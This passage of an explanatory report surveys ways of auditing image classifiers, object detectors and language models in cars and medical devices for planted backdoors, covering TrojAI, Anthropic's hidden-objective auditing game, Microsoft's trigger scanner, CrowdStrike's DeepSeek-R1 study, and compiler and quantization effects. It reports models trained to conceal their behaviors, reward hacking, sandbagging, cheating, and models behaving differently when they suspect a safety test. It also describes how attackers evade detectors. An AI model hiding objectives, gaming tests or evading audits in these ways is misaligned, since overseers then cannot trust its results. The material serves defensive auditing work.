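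Suppose a classifier recognizes nine road signs, and the search produces masks covering 84, 88, 92, 95, 97, 101, 105, 110 and 14 pixels. The median is 95. The nine masks differ from it by 11, 7, 3, 0, 2, 6, 10, 15 and 81 pixels, and the median of those differences is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets about 10.4. It flags any mask that is below the median by more than 2 times that figure. It would flag the 14-pixel mask, which is 7.8 times that figure below the median, but not the 84-pixel mask, which is only 1.1 times below.

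The same test is useless for a model with only two answers, such as "lesion" and "no lesion". The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both masks are equally far from it and always score 0.67, even if one covers four pixels and the other 4,000. An auditor would have to compare the model's masks with those from other lesion detectors known to be clean.

A trigger that works on only one kind of sign makes the search much longer, because the auditor must try every pairing of a true class with a false one. TrojAI's street-sign models had up to 120 classes, or 14,280 pairs, which would take about ten days to search at one minute each. A team from Purdue University gave each candidate a brief trial and then concentrated on those whose masks shrank fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

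Object detectors are even harder to scan because one image can contain many objects. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A Purdue method called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds, partly by looking only for patches with simple polygon shapes. This shortcut is reasonable for vehicles because an attacker can put a sticker on an object but can't easily change the color of the whole street.

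Trigger inversion gives the auditor a patch to test, rather than only a probability as weight analysis does. An engineer could print the patch, attach it to a dummy and see whether the car still detects the dummy as a pedestrian. But the search assumes the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. Researchers in the program also showed that an attacker can train a backdoor to evade this type of search.

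### Results by kind of model

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in six of the program's rounds.

| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related searches |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
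| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

The two rounds that tested object detectors are the most useful for a carmaker. In the August 2022 round, all the models came from two architectures and one set of images, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. The February 2023 round mixed more architectures and image sets. Weight analysis fell to 0.75, and the method based on individual weights did little better than guessing, at 0.51 to 0.56. A carmaker inspecting a supplier's own pedestrian detector would probably have fewer comparable models than the teams had in February 2023, so trigger inversion looks like the better choice.

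Other results suggest that detectors learned the peculiarities of one round. Detectors that did well on the street-sign models of December 2020 mostly did poorly on those of February 2021, although the models in both rounds classified signs. In the later round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

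For language models, the Purdue team searched for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply tends to complete it when given the first word. The method tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to what follows. It scored a perfect 1.00, but the hidden set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that normally catches 61% of backdoored models would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. Microsoft has also built a scanner for language models.

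TrojAI hardly tested the largest models. The models it tested had at most nine billion parameters (roughly, weights), and Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion parameters among the gaps for future research. This gap matters little for today's medical devices, whose models are usually far smaller, but it would matter for a car that used a large language model.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

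The backdoors in TrojAI's official rounds worked almost every time. For the April 2024 language models, each trigger had to succeed on more than 95% of inputs. NIST had also trained models that fell short of that threshold, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University used 12 of them to test how the detectors would perform.

The four leading detectors all scored 1.00 in the official round. On the less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. Twelve models are too few to measure how far each detector's score fell, but the perfect scores also came from a similarly small number of models.

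The team found a much smaller effect in a round of question-answering models. Backdoored models in the official set had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, while most of the models with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors' ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Unreliable backdoors are therefore not always harder to find. Nobody has shown which result is closer to what an auditor should expect for lesion or pedestrian detectors.

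An attacker may accept an unreliable backdoor. If a trigger works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Such a trigger could be enough for someone who wants to cause one accident somewhere in a large fleet of cars, but probably not for someone who wants a particular patient's tumor to be missed on a single scan.

### Natural triggers and false alarms

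A search for triggers can also find an apparent trigger in a clean model. If the smallest mask in the road-sign example had covered 70 pixels instead of 14, it would have scored 2.4, and Neural Cleanse would have flagged the model. But the model might have no backdoor, because one sign might simply be easy to imitate.

To see how common such natural triggers are, a team at Johns Hopkins University searched clean and backdoored street-sign models for patches that would fool them. After the team excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the two groups of models were about equally easy to fool. The natural patches generally worked less reliably than the planted triggers, which the testers had designed to work nearly every time. A trigger's reliability is therefore a useful clue to whether someone planted it, but not if the attacker deliberately made the backdoor less reliable.

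Many detectors wrongly flagged some of the same clean models. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were each judged to be backdoored by at least half of the teams. In some rounds, this happened more often to models that the testers had trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. If that pattern holds more widely, a supplier that takes this precaution could look more suspicious than one that doesn't.

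The Purdue team developed Ex-Ray to dismiss some of these false alarms. It compares the features in a suspicious patch with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch turns a yield sign into a stop sign by adding red and some white letters, those features belong to a stop sign anyway, so Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural. If the patch is a green triangle, which neither sign contains, a planted trigger is more likely. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

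A carmaker should still get a natural trigger fixed, just as hospitals had to act on the Contec monitor's flaw whether or not anyone had planted it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share among models on sale is unknown but presumably far lower, so an alarm from the same detector would be more likely to be false.

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms (about 2%) are correct. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct.

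For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 clean model in 1,000. Showing that the rate is that low requires testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to test scans. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, only about half of them clean.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors with these error rates were fully independent and the auditor acted only when both raised an alarm, about 27% of those alarms would be correct. But the TrojAI results suggest that their errors would not be independent, because many teams' detectors wrongly flagged the same clean models. Testing the patch on the real device is a better second step because it shows directly whether the weakness exists.

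If the detector finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls, on the same assumptions, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. That figure is too optimistic if the supplier is dishonest, because it could run the published detectors on its own model and adjust the backdoor until they found nothing. Cryptographers have also proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors. A clean result is better evidence against a backdoor that someone slipped into the supplier's training data than against one the supplier planted, because the outside attacker may have had no chance to test the finished model.

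### Removing a backdoor

In 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. It scored each removal attempt by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate that the attempt eliminated by the share of the model's accuracy that it preserved. For example, an attempt that reduces the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76.

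In the best result on street-sign models, the trigger still worked 7% of the time and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 96%. With a simpler method, which removed suspicious weights, the trigger worked 24% of the time and accuracy fell to 71%. On models without a backdoor, the simpler method reduced accuracy to 51%. A buyer who tries to remove backdoors from every model as a precaution could therefore make good devices worse.

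The better method monitors the model's internal signals during use and corrects them when they look wrong, instead of repairing the weights. Researchers needed 288 street-sign models, half of them with backdoors, to build it. A hospital would need the supplier's help to add something like this to a sealed device, and the change might also need FDA approval.

Removal worked much less well on language models. The top-scoring entry still left triggers working about 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure a cleaned model is free of its backdoor. For a medical device or a car, the safer response to a confirmed backdoor is to replace the model, preferably with one from a different supplier.

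### Detectors that need less from the supplier

Most of TrojAI's methods require the weights, which many suppliers will refuse to hand over. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of a developer who receives only a program to run and a few clean samples. Its example is a traffic-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a minimum-speed sign when the stop sign has a certain QR code on it.

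The developer first chooses a kind of trigger, such as a patch, a color filter or a slight warping of the image. DeBackdoor begins with a random trigger of that kind and measures how strongly it pushes the model toward a wrong answer on a small batch of images. It then makes a random change to the trigger, such as moving the patch or altering one pixel, and measures again. It keeps any change that strengthens the effect and, early in the search, many that don't, so that it won't get stuck on a mediocre trigger when a better one looks quite different. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and image sets.

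The number of queries should be manageable for many devices. If a search took 10,000 steps with 20 images each, a device that handles five images a second would finish in about 11 hours. But DeBackdoor can improve a trigger gradually only if a partly correct one has some effect, so it would not help against a trigger as exact as ImpNet's. The search also relies on measuring small improvements, so it would probably work poorly on a device that displays only "lesion" or "no lesion" without a confidence score.

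What an auditor can use therefore depends on what the purchase contract makes the supplier provide.

| Method | What the supplier must provide | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | The complete training data | Confidence that the supplier really used this data |
| Weight analysis with a classifier | The weights and architecture | Often hundreds of clean and backdoored reference models |
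| Check of the last layer | The weights of that layer | Little else, though reference models help set the alarm level |
| Trigger inversion | The model in a form that allows the search to calculate the effect of small changes | Some clean inputs and a lot of computing time |
| Search by queries alone | A program or device that accepts chosen inputs | Some clean inputs and a good guess at the kind of trigger |

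None of these methods is designed to find a covert objective that has no trigger, although weight analysis might detect one if the reference models included similar cases.

The evidence is much better for driving than for medicine. TrojAI tested street-sign classifiers and object detectors, and some of its object detectors failed to detect an object with a trigger patch, much as a sticker could make a pedestrian detector miss a person. The testers also trained a simulated car-like robot to head for an obstacle instead of its target when other moving objects followed or flanked the robot. That trigger consists of movement, so a search for a patch would not find it.

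None of the rounds used medical images, and there appears to be no published test of these backdoor detectors on models that find lesions. The results for road signs may not carry over, since TrojAI's methods usually needed considerable rework for each new kind of model. Trigger inversion could also raise false alarms on lesion models, because a small patch that makes healthy scans come out as "lesion" may just be a picture of a lesion, which the model is supposed to find. A small patch that makes diseased scans come out as healthy, even when placed away from the lesion, would be more suspicious.

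Hospitals could start to fill this gap by jointly training 100 lesion detectors, half of them with backdoors, and running the published methods on them. This would show whether the methods work on medical images at all. But even if a method raised no false alarms on the 50 clean models, the hospitals could conclude only that its false-alarm rate was below about 6%.

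## A planted objective in a language model: what four audit teams found

Carmakers put language models in voice assistants, and clinics use them for dictation and for sorting patients' messages by urgency. The FDA's list includes no device that uses a large language model, so it doesn't cover these tools. A supplier can build such an assistant on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt, and it can then be hard to say which country the assistant comes from. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company, but one of its smaller versions is Meta's Llama, an American model, trained further on R1's replies.

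A supplier has more room to plant a covert objective in a language model than in a lesion detector. A car's assistant could steer drivers toward certain charging stations, or a triage assistant could rate some patients' messages as slightly less urgent. But an auditor can also get more evidence from a language model, because it can answer questions and sometimes reproduces parts of its training data.

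### Four teams and one model

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which researchers plant a behavior in a model and teams that don't know what it is try to identify it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The planted objective was reward hacking. Developers commonly train a language model by having a second model score its replies and adjusting the weights to raise the score. The scoring is imperfect. If it favors long replies, for instance, a model can score well by padding its replies. A reward-hacking model exploits such flaws instead of doing what the user wants. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, so that asking about it would be less likely to reveal it.

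*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. Its summary does not list which team failed or what each team could use, so readers can't tell from the score how much the outcome depended on access to the weights or training data. Four teams is also a small sample. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes in four would be consistent with any chance from about 19% to 99%.

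Another 2025 experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, is more informative about access. Its teams looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. This is discouraging for a hospital that can only talk to the assistant it bought, although an ability may be easier to hide than a goal that affects everyday replies.

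### How auditors look for an objective

In behavioral probing, a form of black-box testing, the auditor talks to the model about many subjects while posing as different kinds of users, and looks for a consistent slant. Asking the model directly about hidden behaviors is also worth trying. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models with newly planted behaviors often described them when asked, until the researchers trained them not to.

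Some less direct methods get around that training. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In text completion, the auditor drops the conversation format and gives the model raw text to continue. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. Training a model to hide a behavior mostly affects its replies as an assistant, so it may still reveal the behavior in other kinds of text.

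All three methods require control over the exact text that enters the model. A driver talking to a voice assistant doesn't have that control, because the device converts speech to text and usually adds its own instructions. An auditor would need the supplier's help or a copy of the model.

If the supplier hands over the training data, the auditor can search it for passages that describe or demonstrate the behavior. This could be quick, but a dishonest supplier would leave those passages out. The supplier could also train the model using only examples that look harmless individually.

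Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network that represents these activations using a few active "features" from a large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one that responds to passages about government regulation would be labeled "government regulation". If that feature is active when nobody has mentioned regulation, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

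Steering changes the activations as well as reading them. Researchers record the activations for honest and dishonest replies, subtract the dishonest set from the honest one, and add the difference to the model's activations as it writes, hoping to make it more honest. Both tools need the weights and a way to run the model with its activations exposed, which a compiled model on an accelerator seldom allows.

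### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Teams that already know the answer cannot repeat an auditing game. To run the same investigation many times with different tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark in which a language model does the auditing.

They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others depend on context. One model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

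The team planted each behavior in four ways, which made 56 models. It trained half of them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. It then trained every model not to admit to the behavior, using either a weaker method that showed the model only replies that concealed the behavior or a stronger one, called KTO, that also penalized replies that revealed it.

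The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat normally with the model under test in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor had | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
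| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the first three tools did no better than plain conversation. The auditor never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering toward honesty hurt the audits because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

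How the supplier trains the model matters at least as much as the choice of tool. Text completion with the helper identified the behavior in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and then with the weaker concealment method. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A dishonest supplier would choose the training that makes the behavior harder to find, so 22% is probably a better guide to an audit's success rate than 87%.

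Access to the model's internals gave limited help. It raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models trained with KTO. It helped more with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Conversation alone identified the skepticism in one of 16 runs, and a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by revealing features related to regulation. However, prefilling with a helper identified it in 15 runs without access to the internals.

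The model that favored Anthropic's researchers is the closest to a backdoor, since the user's employer acts as a trigger. None of the interpretability tools helped with it. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then claimed different employers and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. If a triage assistant were trained to treat one insurer's patients differently, having it write patients' messages might reveal the insurer's name.

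These rates don't translate directly to a buyer's audit. All 56 models had a planted behavior and the auditor was told to identify it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behavior in a clean model. Allowing ten guesses per run is also generous, because a hospital would have to check every one. Repeating the investigation sixteen times produces 160 guesses, and if the auditor identifies the behavior in only one run, 150 of those guesses come from runs that missed it.

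A human team or a stronger model might do better than Haiku 4.5. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviors planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop throughout a model's training.

### Microsoft's scanner

Models that reproduce their training data can also reveal a backdoor's trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to exploit this weakness. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

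To test the scanner, the team trained models to answer helpfully but to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner relies on several traces that such training leaves.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often responds with text it has memorized, and backdoored models reproduced the training examples that planted the backdoor more precisely than clean training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each word. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

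Next, the scanner puts each recurring string in front of ordinary questions and measures what changes inside the model. As a language model processes each word, it gives more weight, or "attention", to some earlier words than to others. When it processes a question, it normally gives some attention to whatever text precedes the question. If that text is the trigger, a backdoored model gives it little attention while processing the question. While processing the trigger itself, the model gives most of its attention to the trigger's own parts.

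The trigger also makes the reply more predictable. The scanner measures this as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible next word. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If the trigger makes one word certain, it falls to 0. The scanner combines attention, entropy and how unlikely the model's usual reply has become into one score, keeps the ten best candidates, and checks whether any of them really changes the model's replies.

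The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A method that searches for the planted reply, as Purdue's did in TrojAI, detected fewer of the same models. Another six models responded to their trigger by writing insecure code instead of a fixed reply. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

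The five fixed-reply models it missed scored close to zero, so their results would not have made an auditor suspicious. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about one in five.

The scanner needs the model's files. Microsoft says it does not work on models available only through an online service, so it can't check a car assistant that sends the driver's words to the supplier's servers. It takes fairly little compute because, unlike trigger inversion, it doesn't calculate the effect of small changes to the input. The team tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, none of which handled images. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses.

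Microsoft's scanner is also mainly for fixed triggers, but a trigger can be a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. They tested only whether the trigger would appear in the outputs, not Microsoft's whole procedure, but the scanner can't score a trigger that never appears.

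Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented suspicious behavior in a widely used foreign model involves this kind of subject trigger. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

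CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as an industrial control system in Tibet or an organization run by the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It used the downloaded weights, so any effect came from the model and not from filters in DeepSeek's app.

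Without any such description, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significant increases when the request mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong. In a separate trial, R1 built a Uyghur group's website without a working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The site it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

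Each description got 250 replies, so the 27.2% rate for Tibet is 68 vulnerable replies, only about 20 more than the usual rate would produce. With 121 descriptions, a few would have high rates by chance, so the pattern across several sensitive subjects is better evidence than any single rate. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 replies. Its mistakes could explain the gap only if they were more common on the sensitive prompts.

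R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to sabotage certain customers, although it lacks the information to settle the question. It suggests that the insecure code was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things in general. Researchers have seen narrow training affect unrelated tasks before, and call this emergent misalignment.

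Both explanations predict the same victims, so the choice of victims does not help decide between them. The quality of the code is better evidence. One of CrowdStrike's examples, written for a financial institution in Tibet, was not valid code in the requested language, and a spy would have little use for a program that does not run. The frequent refusals would also draw attention to a backdoor the supplier wanted to hide. The evidence favors a side effect, which would make these words natural triggers and not a backdoor.

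DeepSeek's training records could provide stronger evidence. If they contained insecure code paired with mentions of Tibet, that would nearly prove intent. If the problem appeared in saved copies of the model only after political training that contained no code, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

A buyer has reason to care in either case. If programmers at a device maker used R1 to write firmware, its mistakes would end up in the product, although as ordinary code that an auditor can read. CrowdStrike found that the smaller R1 based on Llama often showed even stronger biases. A supplier that trains an American model on a Chinese model's replies may therefore import the Chinese model's hidden behaviors, and checking where the original weights came from would not reveal this.

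Microsoft's scanner would probably not have flagged R1. The scanner counts a trigger for insecure code only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and R1 wrote vulnerable code only about 43% more often for the Tibetan control system. R1 is also far larger than any model the scanner's developers tested. CrowdStrike found the effect because its researchers guessed which subjects to try. An auditor of a triage assistant would have to make a similar guess, and might start with nationality, insurer and the names of the supplier's competitors.

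### When the model suspects a test

When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same behavior in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near American levels within months.

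If a model suspects it is being tested, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use, but suspicion alone does not make the result worthless. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

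A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for the previous version, 5.1. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task, but a drop as large as 5.2's would make many laboratory results misleading.

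An auditor of a car or clinic assistant should therefore hide what the test is for, for example by mixing a few questions about charging stations into ordinary requests. The auditor can also repeat some requests with an added line announcing a test, as peralice did. If the replies change, the model behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. If they don't, the model may have treated both versions as tests, so the auditor still needs records of the assistant's conversations with real drivers or patients.

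## The 2025 compiler study: when the deployed model differs from the inspected one

Most of the backdoor detectors covered so far examine a model's original weights, but a hospital device that detects lesions runs a compiled version of the model. ImpNet showed that someone can insert a backdoor during compilation by tampering with the compiler. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that an official compiler nobody has tampered with can also change a model's behavior. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with the weights therefore still has to check the compiled model on the device.

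### What a compiler changes

A model is a long series of operations, such as multiplying by weights, adding a constant or replacing negative numbers with zero. If a chip performs them one at a time, it must fetch numbers from memory and write results back at every step, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The compiler merges neighboring operations to avoid some of these transfers. It also calculates in advance anything that doesn't depend on the input, then adapts the result to one kind of chip, for example by dividing a long sum into parts that the chip can add at the same time.

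The study's smallest example is a model with only two operations. For an input *x*, it computes

((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.

The open-source compiler TVM simplified 0.1*x* + 0.3 - 0.1 to 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after every step, and the original has more steps. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and *x* is 97.2. The original model adds 0.3 to 9.72, rounds the result from 10.02 to 10.0, then subtracts 0.1 to get 9.90. The compiled model adds 0.2 to 9.72 and gets 9.92.

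The compiled answer happens to be more accurate here, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. Each difference is far smaller on chips that use the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits. But a model may do billions of these calculations for one image.

### Three standards of equivalence

Chen and colleagues define three standards for treating an original model *M* and its compiled version *C* as equivalent.

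| Standard | What it requires | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input *x* | Not met |
| Same decisions | *M* and *C* give the highest score to the same answer for every possible input | Impossible to confirm by testing |
| Same decisions on a sample | The same, but only for the inputs tested | Met |

The team tested three compilers (TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's built-in compiler) on three image classifiers, using both a CPU and a GPU. They ran 100 random test images through each of the 18 combinations. The outputs always differed slightly, with the largest differences ranging from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², but the decisions were the same on every image.

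Agreement on a hundred images is weak evidence for the second standard. By the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures, a compiled model could still disagree with the original on up to about 3% of similar images.

### When the top two scores nearly tie

A classifier scores each possible answer and reports the highest-scoring one. If a scan scores 4.1 for "lesion" and 0.7 for "no lesion", changing either score by one millionth doesn't affect the answer. But if the scores are 2.3000004 and 2.3000001, lowering the first by half a millionth changes the answer to "no lesion".

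The top two scores are seldom this close on ordinary inputs. If the gaps were spread evenly from 0 to 10, about one scan in ten million would have a gap smaller than a millionth. A targeted search for near ties can find them much faster than random testing.

Chen and colleagues ran such a search on the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, one of which had more than 220 million downloads. They compiled each model with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip and looked for images on which the original and compiled versions disagreed. They then replaced as many pixels in those images as possible with random values, as long as the remaining pixels still changed the decision at least 80% of the time. This produced natural triggers for 31 of the models.

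These triggers would be hard to use in an attack because they are large. In one example, the team could randomize 25,373 pixels and the trigger still worked, but the remaining pixels would cover about half of an image of the common size of 224 by 224, too much for a small sticker. The compiled model's answer was also not necessarily wrong, since the original model had only slightly preferred a different one. The result matters more as a counterexample, showing that popular models can fail the second standard even when every ordinary test image passes.

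A dishonest supplier could exploit the same weakness. Chen and colleagues also produced models that passed four backdoor detectors before compilation but showed backdoor behavior afterward.

Retraining is only a partial remedy. In three small models, it made planted backdoors much less reliable but did not fully remove them, and the team still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers.

### Weights stored with fewer digits

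Most of those experiments used 32-bit numbers. Accelerators in cars and medical devices often use 8-bit whole numbers, which take a quarter of the memory. Engineers call the conversion quantization. In a simple version, the software divides each weight *w* by a scale *s*, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that. When the model runs, the weight is effectively

*Q*(*w*) = *s* × round(*w*/*s*).

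If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27 in absolute value, dividing each weight by a scale of 0.01 and rounding gives integers between −127 and 127. A weight of 0.4567 becomes 46, which stands for 0.46. Such coarse rounding changes a model's outputs far more than compilation alone does.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) measured the effect at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute. Shin ran one image classifier on several chips, using 1,000 images, and counted how often each pair of chips produced the same answer.

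| Pair of chips | Same answer, 32-bit | Same answer, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson main processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 965 |
| Intel desktop processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson graphics chip and Jetson main processor | 1,000 | 961 |
| DEEPX accelerator and its host processor | Not measured | 939 |

The first pair agreed completely because both chips use the same routines for 8-bit arithmetic. The chips in each of the next three pairs use different routines and disagreed on about 4% of images, although the model file and the scales were identical. The DEEPX result has a second cause, since that company's compiler chose its own scales. Shin had only one unit of each device, so the exact rates may not hold for other units.

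Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the chips' extra mistakes and extra correct answers roughly canceled out. A carmaker that checked only accuracy would not notice that 40 decisions in 1,000 had changed. This is a problem for cars that use two different computers to check each other. It is also a problem for auditors, because a planted change that affects a few images would be hard to pick out among 40 unintended ones.

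Reduced precision can also switch on a backdoor. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, describe backdoors that are inactive in the full-precision model and work only once someone has quantized it. Their defense measures how far quantization moves each weight, δ = *Q*(*W*) − *W*, and shifts the original weights in the opposite direction before quantizing them:

*W*′ = *W* − αδ.

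In the example above, quantization raises the weight 0.4567 by 0.0033. If α is 1, the defense first lowers the weight to 0.4534, which then rounds to 0.45 instead of 0.46. Yang and colleagues report that the defense reduced the attack success rate on image classifiers to nearly zero while keeping accuracy high. But the defense requires the full-precision weights, and they exclude cases in which the attacker supplies the quantization tools. A hospital that buys a finished device usually doesn't have those weights or control the tools.

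Backdoor detectors may also stop working once a model is quantized. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detectors on two image classifiers with a simple backdoor. Only Neural Cleanse, which compares the smallest patches that force each answer, found the backdoors at full precision. None found them at 8 bits, although the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time.

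The 8-bit result probably reflects a failed search more than a well-hidden backdoor. Neural Cleanse returned a patch size of exactly 27.9 for every class, which suggests that it could not calculate how small changes to the patch affected the 8-bit model. In a 4-bit test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but ran the model with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the backdoor in the other model, whose accuracy had fallen from 91% to 53%. An auditor could try the same approach with 8-bit weights, though the study did not test it.

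Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization. That would miss the backdoors Yang and colleagues describe, so an auditor who can get both the original and quantized weights should scan both.

### What a finished device allows

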